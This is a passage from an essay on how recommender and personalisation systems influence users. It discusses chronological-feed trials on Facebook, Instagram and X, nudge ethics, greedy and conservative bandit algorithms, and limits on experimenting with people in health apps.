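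Sometimes the baseline barely exists. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t For You* that TikTok begins by inferring a new user's interests from signals such as how long she watches each video, without first asking her whom she wants to follow. A new user therefore has no followed accounts whose posts could be shown in chronological order. Where a platform has both a ranked and a chronological feed, activity in each can affect the other. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an audit of X in which automated accounts browsed both feeds, and warns that what an account does in one may update the model behind the other.

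### Trials that switched off the ranking

In the largest trial of chronological feeds, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move a random sample of consenting users to chronological feeds from October to December 2020, around the US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). The team's summary, Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), reports that people who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user. People on the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the switch cut their time by about a fifth.

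The chronological feed also changed what users saw. Political content rose by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram, and content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69% and 22% respectively. Uncivil posts fell by 43% on Facebook but didn't fall on Instagram. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that untrustworthy content rose because Meta's ranking pushes down sources that repeatedly share misinformation, and chronological order removes that protection. The team still found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

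Many readers took this to mean that ranking has little political effect. The trial by Gauthier and colleagues, which *Nature* published in February 2026, gives a reason for doubt. It ran on X for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. X let people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of participants were already using the chronological one. The team randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, so it could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

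Switching the ranked feed on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the ranked feed off had no detectable effect on these opinions, and the fall in engagement, 0.06 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. This second comparison included three times as many people as the first, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of a detectable effect. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

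Posts by news organisations made up 11% of the ranked feed and 27% of the chronological one, while posts by political activists made up 27% of the ranked feed and 22% of the chronological one. People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the trial, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had been using the ranked feed than in those of people who had never switched to it. Anyone who later went back to chronological order would still have seen those posts.

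The most serious weakness of the chronological baseline is that it treats the list of followed accounts as the users' own choice, although the ranking influenced whom they followed. Switching the ranking off therefore doesn't return users to where they would have been without it, and finding no effect in such a trial is weak evidence that the ranking never had one. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users, perhaps in wanting more control, and may react more strongly to the ranked feed. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but unmeasured traits could still account for some of it.

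A chronological feed may not reliably reduce use. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to chronological order, assuming that users followed anyone they had retweeted in the previous month. Engagement rose in about a third of the months. A simulation is weaker evidence than a trial, but the effect plausibly depends on what people are posting at the time.

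### An interface without incentives

All the baselines so far concern what the system shows. Another baseline would remove the features that keep people using it. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) lists the features the Commission named: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. A version of TikTok without them would stop at the end of each page, wait for the viewer to press play and send no notifications while she was away.

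A video app with its incentives removed would still have to order its videos, so it would also need one of the other baselines. Its stopping points would influence people too, since reaching the end of a page encourages them to leave, though most would probably welcome that. It is also unclear where to stop removing incentives, because even a bright thumbnail or a visible count of likes is a sort of incentive. In some products, the incentive is what the user came for, as with a walking app, which would only count steps if it didn't encourage people to walk.

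### Whether influence can be avoided

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the general argument behind these failures famous in *Nudge* (2008). They imagine the head of a school cafeteria who discovers that children choose more of whatever she puts at the front. She has to put the food somewhere, so she could arrange it to help the children eat well, arrange it at random, or try to give them what they would have chosen on their own. Thaler and Sunstein object to the last option that, if the children's choices depend on the arrangement, there may be no fact about what they would choose on their own. Random order is fair in a way, but it will lead some children to eat badly. Since some choice architecture (the setting in which people choose) is unavoidable, Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the designer may as well help people choose what is good for them.

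The argument is right about ordering, since film services and news feeds must show items in some order. But it doesn't prove as much as designers sometimes want. A feed doesn't have to use the order that maximises viewing time or play the next video automatically, and a walking app doesn't have to send anything.

Critics have also argued that unavoidable influences can differ morally. In a 2010 reply to Thaler and Sunstein, Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch held that it matters whether someone arranges the options to steer people, because a person's choice then partly reflects the designer's tactics and not only her own judgement. Karen Yeung argued in 2017 that what she called hypernudges are more powerful than the layout of a cafeteria counter, because they target one person and are continually updated with data about that person.

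The appeal to intention seems to me the weakest of these replies. A bandit algorithm has no intentions, and a designer who never looks at the algorithm's effects could claim to have none either. An arrangement also stops being accidental once someone has measured its effects. Since the 2020 trial, Meta has known that chronological order shows people more untrustworthy content, so adopting it for everyone would now mean choosing that result.

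Targeting and adaptivity are better grounds for concern. Children can learn that the cafeteria puts fruit at the front, talk about it and walk past. If the counter rearranged itself for each child, and changed again whenever that child walked past, children would have much less chance of noticing or resisting. An adaptive system therefore differs from a fixed one even when both influence people by the same amount, and Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence doesn't capture this difference.

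### Measuring from a baseline that is not neutral

None of these baselines is neutral, but for many purposes that doesn't matter. Suppose that 50% of a walking app's users come to enjoy walking when it personalises their prompts, and 40% do when everyone gets the same prompts. Whatever the share would be under the baseline, subtracting it from both figures leaves personalisation 10 points ahead. Researchers can also say accurately that Meta's ranking reduces untrustworthy content relative to chronological order without claiming that chronological order is how people should read the news.

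The choice of baseline matters much more when we compare how close each policy comes to leaving people alone. If the baseline is no prompts, and 38% of people come to enjoy walking without them, the uniform prompts are 2 points away and the personalised ones are 12. If the baseline is random prompts, and 48% come to enjoy walking with those, the order reverses, with the personalised prompts 2 points away and the uniform ones 8. Designers who train a system to stay near a baseline are therefore making a moral choice when they pick one, and a company could pick whichever makes its product look harmless.

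The best safeguard is to choose the baseline before seeing the results, and to choose something the company could really do instead. For a walking app, that means sending nothing, and for a social network, it probably means showing a chronological feed. If two reasonable baselines give different results, the company should report both. In the trial on X, the chronological feeds were already affected by earlier ranking. To get a baseline that its own system has not shaped, a company would have to randomly assign some new users to it on the day they join, and keep them there.

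## Whether a system can learn enough without intervening

Keeping some new users on a baseline shows a company how people fare without its usual system, but not what would help any one of them. Whether a system could learn that without intervening depends on what it avoids doing. A system that never adapts learns little about how a person would respond to anything new, while one that adapts without deliberately experimenting can learn a great deal if its users' circumstances vary enough. In theory, a system can also keep its users' preferences nearly constant, but only with a suitable catalogue and under strong assumptions about how tastes change.

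### What a system learns if it never adapts

Suppose the walking app sends prompt A to everyone, every morning. Its log still shows, for example, when a user usually walks and how much less she walks in the rain. Such observation is enough for some purposes, as it was for the IBM tool that set a keyboard's repeat delay from ordinary typing. But the log contains no mornings with prompt B, so it can't show how she would respond to B.

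Accidents sometimes provide some of the missing evidence. If a server fault stops the prompts in one city for two days, the company can compare step counts there with step counts elsewhere and estimate what A adds. The comparison is fair because the fault had nothing to do with who felt like walking. A flat phone battery also stops the prompt, but that comparison may be unfair because the battery could have run down while the user was out hiking all day. Server faults are rare, and they usually remove a prompt instead of replacing it with a different one. They also let the company estimate only the average effect across a city, not the effect on one person.

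A system can learn more without intervening if it also uses other people's data. In the standard method for films, which Dean and Morgenstern describe, a service uses many people's ratings to represent each person and each film as a short list of numbers. It can then predict a viewer's rating of a film she has never seen, assuming her tastes stay fixed. The walking app could do something similar if its makers had once sent other people random prompts. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, note that a log of randomised choices is enough to simulate any other learning algorithm of the same general kind. The rarer the least common action is in the log, the longer the log must be. If the app sent B on one morning in ten, simulating 1,000 mornings takes roughly 10,000 logged ones.

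That technique treats each morning as independent of the ones before it, so it can't reproduce how someone changes after a month of B. It also still requires an experiment on other people, and people with similar profiles may respond differently. In PEARL, prompts chosen from people's own stated barriers to exercise did no better than random ones.

A system could avoid experimenting on real people by using simulated users, if the simulations were accurate. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer surveys as each person would. On a standard social survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) was less encouraging. Across 19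 studies, simulations built from detailed personal data gave the right answer about 75% of the time, but simulations built from demographics alone did just as well. The correlation between people's answers and those of their simulations was only about 0.2.

For personalisation the correlation matters more. A simulation can be right 75% of the time by giving the typical answer to every question, whereas the correlation measures how well it predicts who will differ from the typical person, and in which direction. The detailed data improved the correlation, and newer models may do better. But these tests mostly concerned answers to questions, not behaviour over weeks of prompts. The only way to check a prediction of how a particular user would respond to B is to send her B. Being interviewed for two hours may also change the person.

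### How varied circumstances can replace experiments

An app that adapts but never experiments always sends the prompt that currently looks best. If the app compares only the average results of two prompts, this greedy policy can permanently abandon the better one. The risk is lower if the app also accounts for each day's circumstances, such as the weather. One prompt may look best on sunny days and the other on wet days, so the app can try both without ever sending one that it predicts will do worse.

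Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, worked out when a system can learn enough without intervening. They describe each day's circumstances by a list of numbers x, called the context. Each option i has an unknown list of weights βᵢ, and its expected outcome is x·βᵢ, the sum of each number in x multiplied by its weight. The greedy algorithm estimates the weights from past days and picks the option with the highest predicted outcome.

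Suppose a version of the walking app meets their condition. It is given that each prompt adds 300 steps on average, and only has to learn how the weather changes this. Let x be 1 on good days and −1 on bad days, with both equally common. Prompt A, the step count, actually adds 200 steps on good days and 400 on bad days, so its weight on x is −100. Prompt B, the park suggestion, adds 500 on good days and 100 on bad days, so its weight is 200.

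Suppose that, after an unlucky start, the app estimates A's weight at 250, while its estimate for B is correct. On good days it predicts 550 extra steps from A and 500 from B, so it wrongly sends A. The user then walks only about 200 extra steps, and the estimate for A falls. Once that estimate drops below 200, the app switches to B on good days and A on bad days, which is the best policy. Whatever the app's estimates are, one prompt looks better in good weather and the other in bad weather, so each goes out on about half of all days.

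Bastani and colleagues call the general condition covariate diversity. It requires a positive number λ₀ such that, for every list of numbers u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[x xᵀ · 1{x·u ≥ 0}] ≥ λ₀

Here u stands for any difference between the estimated weights of the two options, so the first option looks at least as good as the second on days with x·u ≥ 0. The expression 1{…} equals 1 on those days and 0 on others, and E is the average over all days. The smallest eigenvalue measures how much the circumstances on those days vary in the direction in which they vary least. Under this condition, however wrong the estimates are, each option will look best on a fair share of days, and those days will differ enough from one another for the system to learn all of that option's weights. In the weather example, λ₀ is one half.

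Under this condition, with two options and some milder assumptions, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of time. Each option keeps being chosen, so its estimated weights approach the true ones. The expected loss on day t therefore shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the sum of these losses grows logarithmically. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in this setting, even one that explores. The stuck app's average loss grew from 30 successes after 1,000 prompts to 300 after 10,000. With logarithmic growth, it would rise from 30 to only about 40. One of the milder assumptions is that the two options are seldom almost equally good. Without it, regret can grow with the square root of time, and the loss after 10,000 prompts would be about 95.

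The condition fails if the app is changed slightly so that it no longer knows how many steps each prompt adds on average. Suppose A actually adds 300 steps in any weather, while B adds 500 on good days and 350 on bad ones. The user had a cold when the app first tried B, so the app estimates that B adds 200 on good days and 50 on bad days. A now looks better in all weather, so the app never sends B again, even though the weather varies as much as before.

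In the formula, learning an average requires adding a constant 1 to every context, so x becomes (1, weather). For u = (−1, 0), x·u is −1 every day, so no day counts and the eigenvalue is 0. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out some standard settings. It rules out the ordinary walking app, whose makers most want to know whether one prompt is better overall.

### Weaker conditions and where they fail

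Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* that much less variety can be enough when each option has its own context but all options share one set of weights. A walking app would fit this model if it described every message by the same features, such as its length, its tone and how far it asks the user to walk. The app would then learn something about the other messages from each one it sent.

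Kannan and colleagues let an adversary choose the features each day to make learning as hard as possible, and then added a little random noise to every feature. This approach, known as smoothed analysis, tests whether an algorithm fails in general or only in cases so finely balanced that a slight disturbance would remove them. They prove that the greedy algorithm's regret over T days is, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

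√(T·d) / σ²

where d is the number of features and σ is the size of the noise. Over a period a hundred times as long, this limit is only ten times as high, so the average loss per day falls. But halving the noise quadruples the limit. An app whose messages never vary in their features gets no help from the theorem.

If each option has its own weights, as in the ordinary walking app, noise alone isn't enough. Kannan and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm then needs a warm start, meaning some initial observations of every option. Without enough of them, the algorithm has a fixed chance in some simple cases of losing steadily for ever. The number required doesn't grow with T, so the app wouldn't need to keep experimenting. But a warm start is still a short period of exploration, and some users have to receive those first prompts.

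Raghavan and colleagues strengthened the result for shared weights by showing that the data a greedy algorithm collects under such noise can substitute for the data of any other algorithm, though it takes longer to collect. If the slowdown is a factor of 20, then after 2,000 days the greedy algorithm has at least as much information as the other algorithm had after 100, so its choices are at least as good. Its regret, averaged over the problems the designers consider likely, therefore nearly matches that of the best possible algorithm.

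The more recent theory by Slivkins and colleagues helps explain why small variations can be so powerful. When outcomes depend on the context through fixed weights, a slight variation in every feature is enough to remove all decoys, which are wrong models that correctly predict the outcome of the option they recommend. But every feature has to vary. If only one message mentions the park, the app learns nothing about parks from sending the others, and if it wrongly expects the park message to fail, it may never send it.

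The theorems' other condition, which is harder to check, is that the outcome follows a simple formula, so that observations on mild days can help predict outcomes on hot ones. If the app assumes only that similar situations produce similar outcomes, decoys exist in almost every problem, however varied the circumstances. A person's response to prompts probably doesn't follow a straight line. For example, she might like the park suggestion in all weather except on days when she has already walked to work. The theorems are therefore better evidence that experiments are sometimes unnecessary than that a particular app can do without them.

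Greedy learning also does well in tests on existing data. Bastani and colleagues cite a study in which it beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. In their own simulations on four medical datasets, it was among the best on two and got stuck on another. On the fourth, which concerned doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it scored best although it never gave any patient the high dose. Very few patients needed that dose, so ignoring them barely lowered the average result over the length of the dataset. This is worrying for personalisation, since people with unusual needs have the most to gain from it.

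### Detecting that greedy learning has failed

Designers usually can't tell in advance whether their users' circumstances vary enough, so Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm, Greedy-First, that starts out greedy and explores only if the data suggest that it must. To decide, it checks whether every option is still being tried in varied circumstances, because checking whether its predictions come true would miss a decoy.

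After an initial period of t₀ days, the algorithm sums the matrices x xᵀ over all the contexts x in which it has used a given option, and finds the smallest eigenvalue of the total. This eigenvalue should grow steadily if greedy learning is working. If it falls below λ₀t/4 for any option on day t, the algorithm switches permanently to a method that explores.

Suppose the walking app that stopped sending B after the user's cold had sent it four times, twice in good weather and twice in bad. The smallest eigenvalue for B is then 4, and it stays at 4 because the app no longer sends B. If the designers set λ₀ to one half, the threshold is t/8, which passes 4 on day 33. The app then starts exploring and has a chance to correct its mistake.

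Greedy-First achieves logarithmic regret whether or not covariate diversity holds. When it holds and there are two options, the algorithm will very likely never explore, provided t₀ is long enough. In 1,000 simulated runs with sufficiently varied contexts, it never switched to exploring. When Bastani and colleagues added a constant to the contexts, it switched in 69 runs under one set of assumptions and 139 under another, but still had lower regret than the algorithms that always explored.

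An option that is never the best choice always triggers a switch, because any good algorithm must eventually stop using it. This is awkward but may also be useful. Bastani and colleagues suggest that a person could decide at that point whether to test the neglected option or drop it. In the warfarin data, that would have brought the high dose to a doctor's attention.

### Acting on people without experimenting on them

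A greedy system never gives someone a worse-looking option just to learn from her, which removes one serious objection to personalisation. Kannan and colleagues were partly motivated by cases such as drug trials, where exploring means sacrificing one person's welfare for the possible benefit of others. They also point out that refusing to explore can be unfair, because a lender that doesn't explore never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

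But a greedy app still acts on its user every morning. In the weather example, it sent her the wrong prompt on good days until it learned from her low step counts. She was worse off while it learned, even though nobody had planned an experiment.

Greedy learning can also produce the knowledge that made some experiments objectionable. Suppose an app that sells coaching tracks a user's mood and always sends the offer it predicts will sell best. Her mood varies on its own, so the app records how she responds on good days and bad ones. If she buys more when she is low, the app learns to target her then. This exploits the same weakness as the secret timed trial, which was unacceptable under every account of autonomy. A ban on experiments would not protect her, because the app never ran one on her.

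### Measuring tastes that change with each measurement

Keeping a user's preferences stable is a different problem, because showing her a film to find out whether she likes it may change her taste. Under biased assimilation, each film pulls her towards what she likes and away from what she dislikes. Dean and Morgenstern show that the system can still work out her initial preferences, because it knows which films it has shown her and can allow for their effects.

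Suppose a viewer has an affinity of 0.6 for science fiction and 0.8 for documentaries, and her impressionability, η, is 0.1. The service shows her a science-fiction film and observes 0.6. The film shifts her taste slightly, so when the service then shows her a documentary, it observes 0.77. This understates her original affinity for documentaries, but the service knows that it showed her science fiction first. If it also knows η, it can undo the shift and recover 0.8.

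Dean and Morgenstern prove that a service can learn a viewer's original preferences from her affinities for the films it has shown her if those films span the space of preferences, meaning that between them they cover every independent feature of taste. A service that shows only science fiction can't learn what else she likes, however many films it shows. The result is also local, so the observations distinguish her original preferences from similar ones but perhaps not from very different ones. It assumes that the service observes her affinities without error, but real ratings are noisy. Averaging out the noise would take more films, each of which changes her taste again. Dean and Morgenstern left a method for noisy data to future work.

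Once a service knows a viewer's original preferences, p₀, it can try to keep them from changing. Dean and Morgenstern measure success by the product pₜ·p₀, which is 1 if her preferences on day t are the same as at the start. Regret is the total shortfall from 1 across all days. Always showing the same film, even the one closest to her taste, makes regret grow in proportion to time unless the film matches her taste exactly. A random mix of films can reduce that growth to logarithmic.

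The viewer who likes science fiction and documentaries equally keeps her taste if the system strictly alternates between them, but not if it chooses at random. After a chance run of science fiction she likes it more, so each further science-fiction film pulls her taste harder than a documentary does, and the mix doesn't tend to bring her back to the middle. The system could instead choose at random between two films closer to her taste, such as a realistic space drama and a documentary about a mission to Mars, one 20 degrees to each side of her preferences. Both films would pull partly in the direction she started from, and their sideways pulls would cancel on average.

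The size of these pulls comes from the matrix

Σ = α₁q₁q₁ᵀ + α₂q₂q₂ᵀ + …

where αᵢ is the probability of showing film i and qᵢ is its vector of features. Her preferences tend towards the direction in which Σ is strongest, called its dominant eigenvector. For an equal mix of the two space films, the strength is 0.88 along her original taste and 0.12 at right angles to it. For an equal mix of the pure genres it is 0.5 in both directions, so no direction dominates.

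The logarithmic result requires the catalogue to meet three conditions. The service must be able to reproduce the viewer's original taste with a weighted mix of films she likes. No film may need so much weight that it pulls her towards itself instead. And liking one of the chosen films must never imply disliking another. A large catalogue will probably meet these conditions for someone with common tastes, but people with unusual tastes get the weakest protection, as did the patients who needed a high dose of warfarin. If a viewer's favourite kind of film is missing, the best available mix pulls her towards something slightly different, and the guaranteed limit on regret then grows in proportion to time.

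The result also assumes that each film affects her less than the one before. Dean and Morgenstern replace the constant η with η/(t + s), where s is a fixed number that the proof requires to be large. If her sensitivity stayed constant, every film would keep moving her taste and it would never settle. The limit on regret starts at about 30 times s, so it is not useful until she has watched many more films than that. The result therefore describes the very long run and is a weak guide to someone's first few months on a service.

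Like the system that keeps drawing Bob back to conspiracy theories, such a service would also counteract the viewer's own changes in taste.

### An exercise app designed to be neutral

When Zhu and colleagues built the exercise app in which people compare themselves with others, they wanted to learn which kind of comparison motivated each person without the app itself favouring one kind. They did not aim to keep users exactly as they were, since that would defeat the purpose of a walking app.

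Each day the app showed a participant her step count from the day before and four other people's profiles with theirs. She could preview all four but open only one in full. A bandit algorithm chose which of three sets of profiles she saw. In the downward set, the other people had walked 10 to 40% less than she had, and in the upward set 10 to 40% more. The mixed set had two people below her and two above, all within 20%. The bandit's score gave equal weight to her steps that day and to the change in her motivation to exercise, which she rated from 1 to 5 before and after looking at the profiles.

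Zhu and colleagues left out goals, competition and rankings by step count, which would also have encouraged users to compare themselves with people who took more steps. They spread the profile information over several pages to record what people clicked on, although this made the app slower to use.

The app was neutral only in that it favoured neither direction. The researchers had invented all the profiles and set their step counts, and users' later comments suggested that they took the profiles for real people. On accounts of manipulation that focus on hidden influence, this is a more serious problem than a leaderboard everyone can see.

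The study enrolled 53 people, mostly students, for 21 daily sessions over up to 28 days. Five completed too few sessions, which left 48. For the first nine sessions, everyone saw each set of profiles three times in random order. After that, 25 people continued with random sets, while the bandit chose the sets for the other 23.

The results were weak. Average daily steps fell from 6,617 to 5,869 in the random group and from 5,978 to 5,913 in the personalised group. The smaller fall is weak evidence of a benefit, because the groups started more than 600 steps apart and ended almost level, and the difference between them in the second period was not statistically significant. Motivation rose by 0.15 points per session in the personalised group and 0.02 in the random group. This difference was significant in a simple comparison, but not after Zhu and colleagues adjusted for gender, race and age.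 They acknowledge that the study was too small to detect the effects they were looking for.

It is also unclear what the bandit had learned. Participants had filled in a questionnaire about whether they tended to compare themselves with people who were better or worse off. As the bandit learned, its choices increasingly went against their answers. The answers may have been wrong, because in the random group they had almost no correlation with the profiles people chose (−0.06). Or there may have been little to learn, because individuals showed no consistency in which profiles they picked in the first nine sessions. Consistency rose to 36% in the personalised group and 9% in the random group once the bandit started choosing, but the bandit was also offering people a narrower range to pick from, so the increase may be a small example of a self-reinforcing loop.

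Zhu and colleagues worried that neutrality had made the app less motivating. The fall in steps is consistent with that, and they note that other apps without explicit goals have seen similar declines. But their study couldn't test this explanation, because no group used a version with goals or rankings.

### Whether a neutral learning phase would help

What an app learns in the neutral phase that Ontañón and Zhu suggest may not hold once its motivating features are on. The researchers had removed those features because they expected them to favour upward comparison, and what the app learned carries over only if the features leave the ranking of its options unchanged. Suppose that in the neutral phase upward profiles add 100 steps to a user's day and downward profiles add 200, so the app learns to show her downward ones. If a leaderboard then adds 150 steps to the effect of both kinds, downward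 profiles are still best. But if it adds 150 only to the effect of upward profiles, they now add 250 steps and the app's choice is wrong.

A neutral phase also involves experiments, as in the nine sessions of random profiles. It would resemble the warm start in Kannan and colleagues' theorem, in which a few early observations of each option let an app learn greedily afterwards. But the theorem assumes that the weights stay the same after the warm start, and switching on a leaderboard may change them. The app could then choose the wrong option based on the early data, and a greedy app might not try the other option often enough to correct the error.

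Designers could reduce this risk by treating what they learn in the neutral phase as a first guess and revising it quickly when later data contradicts it. To test whether the guess helps, they could switch on the new features for a group of users who have finished the neutral phase, and randomly assign half to comparisons chosen by the neutral model and half to random ones. If the first half did no better, the neutral phase would have given people a less helpful app for weeks without any benefit.

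## Limiting how much a system experiments on its users

When a system can't learn enough without experiments, its designers can still limit how many it runs. The limit has to allow enough trials to learn something useful, which for a single person is a large number.

### The price of learning about one person

Suppose again that prompt A gets the user out walking with probability 0.5 and prompt B with probability 0.7, which would be a big difference for a phone notification. The app's makers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, which statisticians call 80% power. They also want at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference if the prompts are equally good. The standard formula for the number of trials of each prompt is

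n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))]² / (p_B − p_A)²

Here p_A and p_B are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, 0.6. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is 93 trials of each prompt, or about six months at one prompt a day. If B's success rate were only 0.55, the app would need about 1,565 trials of each, or more than eight years. A bandit can start to favour B long before the evidence is this firm, but it will be wrong more often.

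Most systems therefore pool data from their users. With 100 people, the walking app could collect its 186 trials in two days. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, which describes Oralytics, an app that prompts dental patients to brush their teeth. The trial enrolled 79 people for 70 days each, and the algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt. That was only 140 decisions per person, so the team had the algorithm learn one model from everyone's data and use it for everyone.

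Pooling works less well for unusual people. Suppose B is better for 90% of the walking app's users, with the success rates above, while for the other 10% the rates are reversed. Across all users, B succeeds 68% of the time and A 52%, so the app sends everyone B. The minority then succeeds 50% of the time instead of the 70% they would get with A, and more data won't help, because B is better on average. The app can correct this only if it records something that sets these people apart, such as a bad knee, and uses that in its predictions.

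After the trial, Trella and colleagues simulated it with and without pooling. Average brushing quality, measured in seconds, was 69.7 with pooling and 69.4 without. At the 25th percentile, it was 43.0 either way. Pooling therefore did not harm people who brushed badly, but those people aren't necessarily the ones who respond unusually to prompts.

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* describes ADAPT, the planned trial of activity suggestions, in which each person's model starts from estimates based on an earlier trial and then learns from that person's own data. An unusual patient at first gets prompts suited to a typical one, but her model can adjust them over 36 weeks.

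Learning about one person is easier when feedback comes quickly. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, tested on 80 people, that decides for each question whether to show someone an AI model's answer. The tool receives feedback on whether the person was right as soon as they answer, while a walking app receives a step count only hours later.

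### A fixed exploration rate

The simplest limit is the ε in the epsilon-greedy rule. With ε at 0.1, the walking app sends the worse-looking prompt on one day in twenty. Adjusted for these unequal numbers, the formula gives about 980 days for the same test, and the app sends B on 49 of them. The user gets roughly half as many trials of B, but the test takes more than five times as long.

That is a good exchange if A is the better prompt. If B is better, an app that waited for a firm result would send her the worse prompt on about 930 days, and she would miss about 186 walks. If the app had instead sent each prompt half the time for six months, she would have missed 19. A real bandit would switch as soon as B's average overtook A's, so she would miss fewer than 186, but a low exploration rate still protects a user only to the extent that the prompt the system currently favours is the better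 one.

PEARL, the Fitbit trial, explored much more. Its designers gave the rates in an earlier write-up, Lee, Hegde and colleagues' *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (2025). The bandit chose at random among its twelve options 20% of the time, or 30% when the models behind it disagreed widely. If each prompt affected only that day's walking, the bandit group's first-month lead of 218 daily steps over the group sent random prompts implies that exploration reduced walking by roughly 55 steps a day at the lower rate and 93 at the higher one, both under 2% of what people normally walked.

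More sophisticated exploration may not increase rewards much. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) compared epsilon-greedy with Boltzmann sampling, which picks an option more often the higher its estimated reward. The two earned similar rewards in simulations of Oralytics, but Boltzmann sampling made the statistical conclusions easier for other researchers to replicate.

### A guaranteed share of the baseline's benefit

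A fixed rate limits how often a system explores, but not how much a user can lose. Conservative bandits limit the loss. They compare the system with a baseline policy whose results are already known, and guarantee that at every point the user has had at least a share 1 − α of the benefit she would have had under the baseline. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) states the condition as

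μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × [μ(b₁) + … + μ(bₜ)] for every t

where μ is an action's expected outcome, aᵢ is the action the system took at step i and bᵢ is the one the baseline would have taken. A smaller α means less risk and less exploration.

For the walking app, let the baseline be "always send A", with a success rate of 0.5, and let α be 0.1. The app must then average at least 0.45 successes per morning. Each morning with A adds 0.05 to a surplus that *Conservative Bandits* (2016) calls the budget. The app has no data on B yet, so it must allow for B never working, in which case each trial of B uses up 0.45. Nine mornings of A therefore offset one of B. The user gets B every tenth morning, and the most she can expect to lose in 100 days is five walks.

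The limit loosens if B does well. Suppose B has succeeded on seven of its ten mornings. Its success rate is then at least 0.39, with about 95% confidence, so a trial uses up at most 0.06. Recalculating the first 100 days with this figure leaves a budget of about 3.9, enough to send B on 65 mornings in a row. An app that repeated the calculation every day would need a more cautious estimate, so its limit would loosen more slowly. If α were 0.02, the app would have to send A 49 times before its first trial of B, and would try B only about seven times in the first year.

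*Conservative Bandits* proves that, when each option's average outcome stays constant, applying the guarantee only to the final total instead of enforcing it every day would not improve the best guarantee on regret.

The guarantee has to cover each person separately. If 1,000 users share one budget, the app can stay within a 10% loss by sending B to 100 of them every day, even if B never works. A shared budget makes sense when the aim is to protect a company. *Conservative Bandits* gives the example of a firm that accepts losing at most 10% of the revenue from its default website.

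### Caps, exclusions and stopping

A cap on prompts directly limits the burden on users. It also slows learning, since at three prompts a week the walking app would need 62 weeks for its 186 trials. But the cap may improve the data. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) models prompts that lose their effect with repetition and regain it after a rest. If people respond this way, an app that sends many prompts to learn quickly will mostly learn how they react to too many prompts.

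Designers can also rule out experiments at certain moments. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes how HeartSteps, a series of trials of walking suggestions, withheld suggestions when sensors indicated that someone was already walking. A later version also withheld them from people who might be driving. Designers get no data on prompts at those moments, but they don't need any. Excluding people is harder to justify. An app that never experiments on users with depression spares them the trials, but then gives them prompts tested only on other people.

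A system should also stop testing when the expected benefit of more information is less than the expected harm of collecting it. Suppose the user will keep the app for another 300 days. The app estimates a 10% chance that B is better, and a difference in success rates of 0.1 whichever is better. Knowing for certain which prompt is better would gain her at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 300 = 3 walks on average. Each trial of B loses her 0.08 walks on average, so 38 trials would cancel out the entire gain, even without counting any annoyance. Detecting a difference of this size takes nearly 400 trials of each prompt, so the app should stop.

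This rule allows much more testing if it also counts the benefit to other people. If 10,000 similar users would get the better prompt as a result, the information is worth up to 30,000 walks, and the app could go on testing B on her for as long as she had the app installed.

### How health trials ration their prompts

Health researchers have dealt with these limits most explicitly in micro-randomised trials. An ordinary trial randomises each person once, while a micro-randomised trial randomises whether the app sends a prompt each time it could send one. Researchers then compare what people do after a prompt with what they do after none. Klasnja and colleagues proposed the design in 2015 because theories of behaviour were too coarse to specify when a prompt would help.

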